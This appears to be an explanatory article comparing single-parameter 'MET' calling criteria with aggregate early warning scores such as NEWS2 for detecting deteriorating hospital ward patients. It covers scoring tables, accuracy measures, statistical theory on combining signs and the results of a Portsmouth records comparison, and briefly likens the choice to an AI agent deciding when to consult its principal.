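# Single-parameter calling criteria and aggregate early warning scores: which rule should trigger a call for help?

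## How the two kinds of rule work

Early warning systems are rules for deciding, from a patient's vital signs, when someone on an ordinary hospital ward has become ill enough to need urgent help. Nurses check the same few signs on every patient, anywhere from twice a day to every hour: breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, level of consciousness, and oxygen saturation (the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, measured with a finger clip). Hospitals use two main types of rule. Under single-parameter criteria, staff call for help when any one vital sign passes an extreme limit, regardless of the others. Under an aggregate weighted score, each sign gets points for its distance from normal, and staff call for help when the total reaches a threshold. Single-parameter criteria are common in Australia and the United States, while the United Kingdom's national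 system uses an aggregate score.

People who build AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, face much the same choice. An agent can have several reasons for doubt, so it needs a rule for when to stop and consult its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

### Why a ward needs a rule

Patients whose hearts stop in hospital have often been getting worse for hours. In their review *Rapid response systems* (2017), Patel and Gillon date the recognition of this to 1990, when Schein and colleagues studied 64 patients and found that breathing or mental function had often deteriorated before the arrest. In 1998, McQuillan and colleagues reported something similar for patients who went to intensive care unexpectedly. Many of the warning signs were ones that nurses already routinely write on the chart.

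Surveys link about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK to poor monitoring, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Others often occur because help came late or came from someone without the right skills.

A fixed rule gives nurses a reason to call for help that doesn't depend on their own confidence. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, note that a shared score makes it easier for nurses to seek senior help and prevents arguments about whether a patient needs a review. But staff don't always call when a patient meets the rule. Patel and Gillon report that in MERIT, a trial that randomised 23 Australian hospitals, staff in the hospitals with a calling rule summoned the team for only 30% of the cases that met it, and only 19% of the relevant patients had a complete set of observations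 on record. They also cite studies in which a delay of as little as half an hour was associated with a higher risk of death.

A call for help brings the rapid response team, staff with critical care skills who go to the ward instead of waiting for the patient to reach intensive care. The medical emergency team (MET) is the early Australian form of this team. Single-parameter rules are often called "MET criteria" because hospitals wrote them to summon the MET.

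### Single-parameter criteria

Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, print a typical set of these rules. Staff call the team if any of these is true of the patient:

- breathing below 5 or above 30 breaths a minute, or no breathing at all
- pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, or cardiac arrest
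- systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) below 90 mmHg
- a sudden fall in consciousness, such as a drop of more than 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of responsiveness that runs from 3 to 15
- repeated or prolonged seizures
- a threatened airway
- serious worry among staff for any reason not on the list

A single-parameter rule joins its criteria with "or". If each sign has a lower and an upper limit, the rule fires when at least one reading is outside its limits. Each sign is judged separately, so a pulse of 138 does not make a breathing rate of 29 count for more. Staff also don't have to add anything up, which is a real advantage in the middle of the night.

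A typical set of single-parameter criteria triggers only one response, which Smith and colleagues describe as "all or none" because either the whole team comes or nobody does. Patel and Gillon call this arrangement "ramp-down". It is common in Australia and America, and the hospital sends its full resources at once, then releases the people it doesn't need. Definitive help arrives early, but the hospital must keep a highly trained team on standby, critical care staff are drawn away from their own patients, and junior staff may hesitate to summon so many people.

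Worry, the last criterion on the list, can account for a large share of calls. Patel and Gillon cite one analysis in which most "worried" calls concerned changes in breathing too subtle to cross a numerical limit. Threatened airways and seizures are rare triggers by comparison. Smith and colleagues quote a ten-year record in which threatened airways prompted 2% of calls and seizures 0.6%.

There is no agreed set of limits. Smith and colleagues gathered 44 sets, and the upper limit for breathing rate is 25 breaths per minute in some and 40 in at least one. Several include temperature or oxygen saturation, which the typical set leaves out.

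### The National Early Warning Score

The best-known aggregate weighted score is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2012 as NEWS and revised in 2017 as NEWS2. A nurse gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points and adds 2 if the patient needs extra oxygen. The points below come from the College's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), and the last column shows typical MET limits for comparison.

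| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Typical MET limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or less; 25 or more | below 5; above 30 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | none |
| Breathing air or extra oxygen | air | – | oxygen | – | none |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | below 90 |
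| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | below 40; above 140 |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, responsive only to voice or pain, or unresponsive | sudden fall |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | none |

The points for the seven rows add up to a total between 0 and 20, and the rule triggers a call when the total is at least *T*, a threshold the hospital chooses. NEWS2 also has a second saturation scale for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, most often because of chronic lung disease. Doctors aim to keep these patients' saturation at 88–92%, so 90% scores 0 on that scale, while 97% on extra oxygen scores 3 because it signals too much oxygen.

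The uneven steps in the scoring reflect clinical judgement. A high temperature scores at most 2 points. High systolic blood pressure scores 0 up to 219 mmHg and 3 above that, because low or falling pressure is the more informative sign in acute illness, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012). Consciousness scores either 0 or 3.

Each numerical MET limit in the last column is at or beyond the point where NEWS gives a reading its maximum of 3 points. A patient whose readings meet the typical MET rule will therefore also score 3 on at least one NEWS measurement. NEWS adds no more points for more extreme readings, so breathing rates of 25 and 45 both score 3.

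The response depends on the total score. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) and the main report of the same year set out the following steps, in which "escalation" means passing the patient to someone with more authority or skill.

| NEWS2 result | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
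| 1–4 | every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 in any one sign | hourly | A clinician skilled in acute illness, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | hourly | A ward doctor or acute team nurse reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to call a critical care team |
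| 7 or more | continuous | A team with critical care and airway skills makes an emergency assessment, and usually moves the patient to a higher-dependency area |

British hospitals therefore tend to "ramp up", starting with whoever the score justifies and adding people if the first responders can't manage the problem. This teaches junior doctors more and may cost less, but it can lose time while a first responder works out that the patient needs someone else.

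Workload influenced the choice of 5 and 7 as thresholds. A threshold needs to be low enough to allow early treatment but high enough not to overwhelm the responders. The Royal College of Physicians' 2012 working party examined the trigger rate, the share of all observations on which the rule fires, in a year of records from Portsmouth, England. In the acute medical unit, the score would have fired on 28% of observations with a threshold of 4, roughly 20% with a threshold of 5, and about 10% with a threshold of 7.

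In NEWS, a score of 3 in any one sign is a trigger separate from the total. The working party added it because its members felt that staff could not ignore an extreme value in one sign. This makes NEWS a combination system, a rule triggered by either a high total or one extreme sign. In 2012 a single 3 counted as medium risk, the same as a total of 5 or 6. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) moved it to its own lower tier, "low–medium". Here too, staff concern overrides the score, and the College tells clinicians to escalate whenever they think it necessary.

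### Two patients under both rules

Patient A breathes 32 times a minute and is otherwise normal. The typical MET criteria call for help when the rate is above 30, so staff call the team at once. On NEWS, the breathing rate scores 3 and everything else scores 0, for a total of 3. If the hospital used only the total, a nurse would assess the patient, and the next full set of observations might be four to six hours away. This failure, in which one extreme value is hidden in the total because everything else is normal, is called masking. To prevent it, NEWS has a separate rule for any single measurement that scores 3. Under that rule, Patient A gets hourly observations and an urgent review by a ward doctor, whereas under the MET criteria critical care staff would have come.

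Patient B breathes 22 times a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 94% on air, a pulse of 112, a systolic pressure of 105 and a temperature of 38.4°C, and is fully alert. None of these readings reaches a MET limit. The pulse would have to rise by another 29 beats a minute, the breathing rate by 9, or the systolic pressure fall by 16 to trigger a call, so the team comes only if a nurse is worried. On NEWS the same readings score 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, enough for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Although none of the five readings is alarming alone, together they fit a serious infection. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to consider sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, at a total of 5 or more in anyone with a known or likely infection.

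These two cases can't support much of a conclusion, because both results depend on where the limits are set. If patient B's pulse slows from 112 to 110, the total drops to 6 and the emergency becomes an urgent review. If patient A's breathing slows from 32 to 30, the MET rule no longer triggers a call. Other hospitals' limits would also change the results. Among the 44 sets that Smith and colleagues collected, some put the upper breathing limit at 32, 36 or 40 and would not trigger a call for patient A. A set from 1998 triggers at a pulse above 100 or a temperature above 38.0°C, and patient B meets both criteria. A single-parameter rule can pick up patients like B if its limits are tight enough, but it will then also trigger calls for a great many people with a mild fever.

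Adding up the points hides which measurements they came from. A patient with a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.2°C and a saturation of 95% scores 3, the same as patient A. Holland and Kellett point out that a doctor who answers a high score has to break it down at the bedside to find out what is wrong.

### Where the systems came from

Doctors at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the medical emergency team at the start of the 1990s to bring the skills of a cardiac arrest team to patients who had not yet arrested. Lee and colleagues described it in 1995 in a study of 522 calls. Patel and Gillon report that reduced consciousness and abnormal blood pressure were the most common reasons for calling.

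Two years later, in 1997, Morgan and colleagues in England proposed the first aggregate weighted score. Its purpose was to get skilled people to the bedside in time, and Holland and Kellett stress that Morgan's group never meant it to predict who would die. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) followed in 2001, and hospitals then adapted the idea freely. By 2010, London's hospitals alone were using eleven different systems. A nurse who changed jobs could find that the same pulse rate scored different points, which the Royal College of Physicians considered potentially dangerous.

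In 2010 Prytherch and colleagues published ViEWS, a score they derived from 198,755 sets of observations on medical patients in Portsmouth. The Royal College's working party made small changes to it based on clinical opinion and issued the result as NEWS in 2012. Its members were fairly open that they cared more about getting the whole health service to use the same score than about finding the best one.

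NEWS2 introduced the second oxygen scale and the 3 points for new confusion in 2017, but kept the same principle. Holland and Kellett argue that the revision made the score more complicated and less sensitive without helping the lung patients it was meant for. They report that only 64.5% of UK hospitals had adopted it by 2021.

New South Wales also standardised, but it chose single-parameter rules. Its Between the Flags programme, which began in 2010, uses an observation chart with coloured bands. A single vital sign in the yellow band prompts a review by the ward's own clinicians, and one in the red band prompts a call to the rapid response team. Smith and colleagues count a graded response as an advantage of NEWS over MET criteria. Between the Flags suggests that the advantage comes from having more than one threshold, which is possible with either kind of rule.

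### How researchers measure a rule's accuracy

Most studies of accuracy run a rule over old hospital records. For every set of observations, researchers work out whether the rule would have fired and then check whether something bad happened soon afterwards. Smith and colleagues did this with 2,245,778 sets from Portsmouth, counting death, cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours as a bad outcome. Such an event followed 20,705 of the sets, or 0.9%. Scaled down to 10,000 sets, their results for a NEWS threshold of 7 look like this:

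| | Event within 24 hours | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 41 | 258 | 299 |
| Rule stays silent | 51 | 9,650 | 9,701 |
| Total | 92 | 9,908 | 10,000 |

Four of the usual measures come straight from these counts.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of observations followed by a bad outcome on which the rule fires: 41 of 92, or 45%.
- **Specificity** is the share of observations not followed by a bad outcome on which the rule stays silent: 9,650 of 9,908, or 97%.
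- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are followed by a bad outcome: 41 of 299, or 14%.
- **Trigger rate** is the share of all observations on which the rule fires: 299 of 10,000, or 3%. It stands in for workload.

About six in seven alerts were false alarms, despite a specificity of 97%, because bad outcomes were rare. With 9,908 uneventful observations, a false-positive rate of 2.6% produced 258 false alerts, compared with 41 true ones. If bad outcomes were ten times as common and the rule's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would be about 63%. Some researchers report the number needed to evaluate, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. Here it is about 7, meaning staff would assess seven alerts for each one that preceded an event.

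The 3% trigger rate is also lower than the College's working party predicted for a threshold of 7. Its estimates from the same hospital were about 10% on medical wards and 4% on surgical wards, so there is reason for some caution about workload forecasts.

These counts describe one threshold. Lowering it catches more events but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every possible threshold traces the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the score's performance in a single number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen observation followed by an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen one not followed by an event, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, it is useful for comparing scores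 but less useful for running a ward, where somebody has to choose a threshold.

A set of MET criteria has fixed limits and gives one yes-or-no answer, so it appears on that plot as a single point rather than a curve. Smith and colleagues therefore compared the designs by checking which side of the NEWS curve each MET point fell on. They repeated the comparison using an efficiency curve, which plots sensitivity against trigger rate to show how many alerts a hospital must handle to catch a given share of events.

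Two features of this method affect every figure it produces. First, it counts observations rather than patients. The Portsmouth records hold about 22 sets of observations for each hospital stay, so a patient who scores 7 on six successive rounds adds six alerts to the table. Second, and harder to fix, it counts a call as a false alarm when the team saves the patient, because no bad outcome follows. For this reason, Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm and would judge it by the fires it helps to prevent or put out, not by how well it predicts which buildings will burn down.

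## What statistical theory says about "any one" and "add them up"

Statisticians have compared these two kinds of rules since the early 1930s, mostly without hospitals in mind. They look for the best way to turn several noisy measurements into one yes-or-no decision. Tippett proposed using only the most extreme measurement, and Fisher proposed a form of adding them up.

Neither rule is better in every case. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, start from Birnbaum's 1954 proof that any rule which always counts stronger evidence for more is the best possible rule for detecting some pattern of abnormality. The choice therefore depends on the pattern, with illness that shifts many signs a little favouring "add them up" and illness that shifts one sign a long way favouring "any one". *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances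 or p-values* (2007) quotes Egon Pearson's 1938 remark on the "difference in character" between these two situations.

### Adding up evidence about one hidden state

Suppose a patient is either stable or deteriorating, and the nurse can't see which. Each reading is evidence, and its likelihood ratio measures its strength. The ratio is how many times as common the reading is in deteriorating patients as in stable ones. If a pulse of 112 is three times as common in deteriorating patients, its likelihood ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the patient is stable.

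Now suppose the signs are independent once the patient's state is fixed, so that among deteriorating patients a fast pulse doesn't make a fever any more likely, and the same holds among stable ones. The ratios for the separate signs then multiply, which means that their logarithms add:

log LR (all signs) = log LR (pulse) + log LR (breathing) + … + log LR (temperature)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, implies that this sum is the best available test. Among all rules with the same false alarm rate, a cut-off on the combined likelihood ratio detects the most cases. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* applies the lemma to medical tests and estimates the combined risk with logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs.

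Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) found that a bad outcome followed 0.83% of observation sets in Portsmouth, which is odds of about 1 to 119. Suppose, for illustration, that each of patient B's five slightly abnormal readings has a likelihood ratio of 3. One such reading would raise the odds only to about 1 to 40, too low to prompt a call for help. Together, the five ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which would raise the odds to about 2 to 1. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be a good deal lower.

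For normally distributed signs, the log-likelihood ratio of one reading is *d*·*x* − *d*²/2, where *x* is the reading in standard deviations from its usual value and *d* is how far deterioration shifts the average of *x*. If every sign shifts by the same *d*, the only part of the total that varies between patients is the plain sum of the readings, which is why Heard and Rubin-Delanchy find the plain sum most powerful in this case. If some signs shift further than others, the best test gives those signs more weight.

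A points table is a rough version of this sum, with the logarithms rounded to whole numbers. Jarvis and colleagues report that an automated check supported the boundaries in NEWS, with below-average risk for readings that score 0 and above-average risk for those that score 1 or more. A reading raises a patient's risk above the average exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1, so points in NEWS start at about the right place. The table is cruder at the two ends, because normal readings score 0 when strictly they should count as evidence against trouble, and very extreme ones score no more than 3.

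### When one sign is enough

Some dangers show up in only one vital sign. For example, an abnormal heart rhythm can raise the pulse to 160 while the patient is alert, breathing normally and free of fever. The pulse alone is a reason to call, and a normal temperature doesn't change that.

If exactly one of six signs has shifted by *d* and nobody knows which, the lemma still applies, but the likelihood ratio is now the average of six terms, one per sign, each equal to *e* raised to the power *d*·*x* − *d*²/2, where *x* is that sign's reading in standard deviations from normal. With a shift of 3 standard deviations, a reading of 3 gives a term of 90 and a reading of 1 gives a term of 0.2. The largest reading therefore dominates the average, and the best test is nearly the same as checking whether any one sign is extreme.

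*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows how large this advantage can get with very many measurements. It compares a test on the largest reading with a test on the sum of squared readings, which is a fair stand-in for an early warning score because low and high readings both add to it. To detect a shift in just one of *p* measurements, the sum-of-squares test needs the shift to be at least roughly *p*^(1/4) standard deviations, while the largest-reading test needs about √(2 log *p*). For a genetic scan with a million measurements, that is about 32 standard deviations against 5.

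The advantage reverses as more measurements shift. With 10,000 measurements, the sum of squares is close to the best possible test when 100 or more shift, and the largest-reading test is the best choice when 10 or fewer shift. Between those numbers, both perform worse than a third method, "higher criticism", which counts how many readings pass each of a series of cut-offs and compares the counts with those expected by chance.

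These comparisons assume that all the real shifts are the same size. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) drops that assumption, and the largest-reading test then looks considerably better. This seems relevant to sick people, whose vital signs rarely all shift by the same amount.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are much less keen on "any one". They identify a peculiar case in which going by the most extreme result is exactly optimal, where all the other results behave normally except that none may be more extreme than the abnormal one. They conclude that the method is "very difficult to justify in practice". But a ward doesn't need an exactly optimal rule, and when one sign moves a long way, "any one" is close enough to optimal that this condition hardly matters.

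The two formulas describe what happens as the number of measurements, *p*, grows without limit, so they can't settle the matter for a bedside chart with six vital signs. At *p* = 6 they give 1.6 and 1.9, which would put the sum of squares ahead even when only one sign has shifted. It is better to do the calculation for six signs directly.

### How false alarms build up

Each criterion added to an "any one" rule adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the specificity of the combined rule is the product of the separate specificities (Böttcher and Felder, 2025, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*). For example, if six independent signs each raise a false alarm 1% of the time in stable patients, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the sixth power, or 94.1%, so the rule raises a false alarm 5.9% of the time.

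When any one criterion can trigger a call, the false alarm rate is at most the sum of the separate rates, even if the signs are not independent. Six criteria at 1% each therefore give at most 6%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives this limit for two tests, under the name "believe the positive".

To bring the overall rate back to 1%, a hospital would have to cut each sign's rate to about 0.17%. For a normally distributed sign, that moves the limit from 2.3 to 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. This is the statistical reason single-parameter limits tend to be so extreme, and why they miss patients whose signs are all moderately bad.

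True alarms build up in the same way. If each sign catches 10% of deteriorating patients, six independent signs would together catch 47%. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how common deterioration is and how bad a needless call is compared with a late one. Böttcher and Felder examined tests for prostate cancer, bowel cancer and coronary artery disease, and in all three the best rule changed with the probability of disease and the balance of benefit and harm from treatment.

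### Six signs with the same false alarm budget

The author calculated the figures in this example. It assumes six independent, normally distributed signs, measured in standard deviations from their usual values, with high readings bad. Each rule may raise a false alarm on 5% of the observations of stable patients. The sum then fires when the six readings total more than 4.03, and "any one" fires when any reading exceeds 2.39. The table shows the share of deteriorating patients that each rule detects.

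| Effect of the illness | Sum | "Any one" | Both rules, half the budget each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six signs shift by 0.8 | 62% | 29% | at least 50% |
| Three signs shift by 1.5 | 58% | 48% | at least 45% |
| Two signs shift by 2 | 50% | 59% | at least 47% |
| One sign shifts by 3 | 34% | 74% | at least 65% |

In the top row, the six small shifts raise the average total to 4.8, above the threshold of 4.03. Any one reading must be at least 1.59 standard deviations above its new average to reach the single-sign limit of 2.39. This happens less than 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the six readings reaches the limit is only 29%. In the bottom row, the one large shift raises the average total to only 3, below the threshold, but that sign passes its own limit 73% of the time.

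The better rule changes somewhere between two and three shifted signs. This crossover point depends on the sizes of shift in the table, so it is only a rough guide.

The last column covers a hospital that runs both rules at once, each limited to a 2.5% false-alarm rate. Together they raise false alarms at most 5% of the time. They detect at least as many patients as the better of the two rules would alone at 2.5%, an inequality that *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) sets out for tests of this kind. The true detection figures are somewhat higher than this minimum because each rule catches some patients the other misses.

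Splitting the budget between the two rules falls short of the better rule by at most 12 percentage points when all six signs shift and at most 9 when one does. Using only the wrong rule falls short by 33 and 40 points, respectively. Splitting is therefore a good choice for a hospital that doesn't know which kind of illness its next patient will have. It is less worthwhile when two or three signs shift, because either rule alone then does reasonably well.

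Statisticians give much the same advice for larger problems. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, proved that with very many measurements the sum and the largest reading become almost independent, even if the measurements are correlated, provided they aren't correlated too strongly. A test that uses both therefore combines two nearly independent pieces of evidence, and in their simulations it performed well whether few or many measurements had shifted. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes a version of the combined test for data with more outliers, which is also competitive whether few or many measurements have shifted. With only six signs, the sum and the largest reading are clearly related, so a ward can rely only on the "at least" figures.

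The added protection has such a small drawback only if the hospital splits the allowed false alarms between the two rules. If it adds a single-sign trigger without raising the threshold for the total, false alarms increase.

### Compensation and masking

Psychologists who study decisions call a rule compensatory if a good value on one factor can make up for a bad value on another. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a higher test score and the other with better college grades. Most judges would let an applicant's strength on one measure offset weakness on the other, as adding the two measures does. A non-compensatory rule doesn't allow this, so a driving examiner will fail a candidate who runs a red light even if they parked well.

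An aggregate score is compensatory, unlike a single-parameter rule. Compensation is harmful when it masks a dangerous sign, as with patient A, whose dangerous breathing rate produced a NEWS total of only 3. Normal readings add nothing to the total, but they don't cancel the abnormal one, because NEWS has no negative points. No sign can reach the threshold by itself because each scores at most 3, so a total of 5 needs at least two abnormal rows in the table and a total of 7 needs at least three.

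A low total in such a patient may or may not be a mistake, depending on what is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breathing rate of 32 has a likelihood ratio of 20 and each of the five normal readings has a ratio of 0.7. If all six signs reflect one hidden state, the combined ratio is 20 × 0.7⁵, or about 3.4, and the risk of a bad outcome rises only from 0.83% to about 3%. The normal readings are then evidence that the patient is all right, and the low total is correct. If the breathing rate points to a separate danger that doesn't affect the other signs, the normal readings are irrelevant and the ratio stays at 20. The risk is then about 14%, even though a points table gives the same total as in the first case.

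The cap of 3 points makes the problem worse, and adding scores doesn't require one. Fisher's method adds the negative natural logarithm of each result's probability when nothing is wrong, so rarer results always add more to the total. A 1-in-10 result adds 2.3, a 1-in-1,000 result 6.9, and a 1-in-a-million result 13.8. A single extreme reading can therefore make the total high on its own. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* reports that Birnbaum found this method had "somewhat more uniform sensitivity" than its rivals for most of the problems he looked at.

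A hospital could go further and give 7 points to any reading that would meet the MET criteria. Its score would then contain a complete "any one" rule. The two designs therefore overlap, and much of the difference between them depends on how many points an extreme reading can receive.

### Correlated signs and missing readings

The argument for adding up scores assumes that the signs are independent, but vital signs aren't. A patient with failing lungs will often breathe fast, have low oxygen saturation and need extra oxygen. NEWS gives up to 3, 3 and 2 points for these, so one failing organ can produce a total of 8 with every other sign normal. Such a patient may well need the emergency team. Still, the second and third signs largely repeat the information in the first, and a proper likelihood ratio would include only the information they add.

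Dawes describes a similar problem in a study of police bullets in Denver. The researchers weighted three qualities equally: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The last two turned out to be almost the same measurement, since both depend on how far a bullet penetrates. So penetration received about two-thirds of the total weight.

Correlation between signs lowers the false alarm rate of "any one" and raises that of "add them up". Under "any one", false alarms start to coincide, and several signs crossing their limits together still make only one alert. *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) includes simulations of a rule based on the most extreme result, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.0% with independent results, 4.5% at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.7% at 0.6. The share of real effects the rule detected also fell, from practically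 all to 75%.

Correlated readings rise and fall together, so high totals occur by chance more often. In the six-sign example, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of signs would raise the sum's false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, by the author's calculation. Raising the threshold brings the rate back to 5%, but the sum then detects only 34% of patients whose signs all shift by 0.8, down from 62% when the signs are independent, because correlated signs carry overlapping information.

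A hospital that sets its threshold from its own records will get the false alarm rate roughly right without modelling the correlations between signs, because the records already reflect them. Correcting the weights is harder and requires fitting all the signs together, as logistic regression can, instead of setting the points one sign at a time.

Missing readings are a bigger problem for a sum than for an "any one" rule. If a nurse skips the temperature and the chart adds nothing for it, the temperature is in effect scored as normal. Patient B's total would drop from 7 to 6, below the emergency threshold. Under an "any one" rule, a missing reading disables only that sign's limit.

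In the six-sign example with every sign shifted by 0.8, losing one reading cuts the sum's detection rate from 62% to 49% and the "any one" rate from 29% to 25%. The sum's rate falls further but is still about twice the "any one" rate. Software could lower the threshold to suit five signs, which would raise the sum's rate to 56%. Neither rule protects against losing the one reading that would have been extreme.

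A missing reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the estimated risk unchanged, whereas a normal reading has a ratio below 1 and lowers the estimate. Scoring a missing reading as 0 points, the same as a normal one, therefore always biases the score against calling for help.

### Why crude weights do nearly as well

Dawes explains why whole-number points from 0 to 3, adjusted by a committee, often work almost as well as the ideal points, which are log-likelihood ratios. He compared "proper" linear models, whose weights are fitted to the data, with "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

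In one study, researchers predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students in Illinois from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. Human judges' predictions from the same measures correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 from fitted weights on fresh data. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against a student, and the average correlation was 0.51.

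Fitted weights did better than equal weights in a study of 861 psychiatric patients, which used eleven test scores to tell psychosis from neurosis. They reached 0.46 on fresh data, against 0.34 for equal weights. Sample size probably explains much of the difference. Dawes estimates that fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 to 20 observations per input. The Illinois study had 9 students per measure, and the psychiatric one had 78 patients per score. Hospitals with millions of observation sets are far above Dawes's threshold, so a shortage of data does not justify using crude points.

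The better justification for using imperfect weights is that weights near the best ones give almost the same results, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Even fairly different weights tend to produce similar scores. For example, if two inputs are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double and one that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80.

This works only if the inputs are on comparable scales and a higher value of each input always means more risk, or always means less, whatever the other inputs show. Raw vital signs fail the second condition, because a pulse of 35 and a pulse of 150 are both dangerous. A points table fixes this by scoring distance from normal. Dawes thinks people are good at this sort of coding but bad at adding up the results. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict survival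 time, but a statistical model using the features those doctors had coded did.

Jarvis and colleagues tested the idea on vital signs by simplifying 36 published early warning scores so that each sign scored 0 if normal and 1 if abnormal. In about 1.56 million observation sets from Portsmouth, the simplified NEWS separated high-risk from low-risk observations better than every full score except NEWS itself. Knowing how abnormal each sign was added fairly little to knowing which signs were abnormal.

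That is some evidence that patients in trouble on hospital wards usually have several abnormal signs at once, which favours adding them up. It is weaker evidence about the rare patient with one extreme sign, because such patients hardly affect an average over a million observations. The stripped-down score is even more likely to mask their extreme sign, and would give Patient A 1 point.

Crude weights are also a bigger drawback on a ward than in Dawes's studies. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations take no account of how serious different errors are. Dawes replied that most choices involve picking the best few from a list, which requires only a good ranking. That is a fair answer for university admissions, but a nurse has to decide about each patient whether to call. With a threshold of 3, the stripped-down NEWS gave warning before about as many bad outcomes as the full version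 did with a threshold of 5 (93.1% against 92.6%), but it would have triggered for 145 patients a day across the hospital instead of 118.

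## Accuracy studies on hospital records

In hospital records, aggregate scores have usually detected more deterioration than single-parameter criteria for the same number of false alarms. The advantage is fairly large in the best-known study, but it shrinks when researchers choose better limits for the single parameters. There is little or no clear advantage among emergency and maternity patients.

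### NEWS against 44 sets of MET criteria

In the most thorough direct comparison, Smith and colleagues applied NEWS and 44 sets of MET criteria to the Portsmouth records. A fair test is to compare each set with the NEWS threshold that has the same specificity and see which has the higher sensitivity. The table does this for two sets by Bell and colleagues, then adds a much looser one by Harrison and colleagues. The last three columns are calculated from the published percentages and the length of the study, 952 days.

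| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observations flagged before an event (of 20,705) | False alarms | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 7 or more | 44.5% | 97.4% | 9,200 | 57,900 | 70 |
| Bell, restricted | 32.7% | 97.4% | 6,800 | 57,900 | 68 |
| NEWS of 6 or more | 56.0% | 95.2% | 11,600 | 106,800 | 124 |
| Bell, standard | 42.4% | 95.3% | 8,800 | 104,600 | 119 |
| NEWS of 4 or more | 76.1% | 85.1% | 15,800 | 331,500 | 365 |
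| Harrison, early signs | 71.2% | 71.5% | 14,700 | 634,100 | 682 |

Bell's standard criteria come from a Scandinavian university hospital and are fairly typical. For example, they trigger a call when the pulse is below 40 or above 130, or the breathing rate is below 8 or above 30. At a specificity of about 95%, NEWS flagged roughly 2,800 more observations than Bell's criteria did, out of the 20,705 that came before a death, cardiac arrest or unplanned move to intensive care. It also raised about 2,200 more false alarms, but that difference could come largely from rounding in the published percentages.

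Those 2,800 observations come from fewer than 2,800 patients. Only 3,870 hospital stays included an event, with about five observations in the day before each one, so some of the extra alerts are earlier or repeated warnings about patients whom Bell's criteria also caught. To check whether repeated observations had distorted the comparison, Smith and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples with one observation per stay. The rules kept essentially the same positions in these samples.

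Fourteen of the 44 sets were more sensitive than NEWS at its emergency threshold of 7, and all fourteen raised more false alarms. Harrison's early signs, the most sensitive of them, would have produced nearly 700 alerts a day in a hospital of about 1,000 beds. NEWS with a threshold of 4 caught more events with just over half as many alerts.

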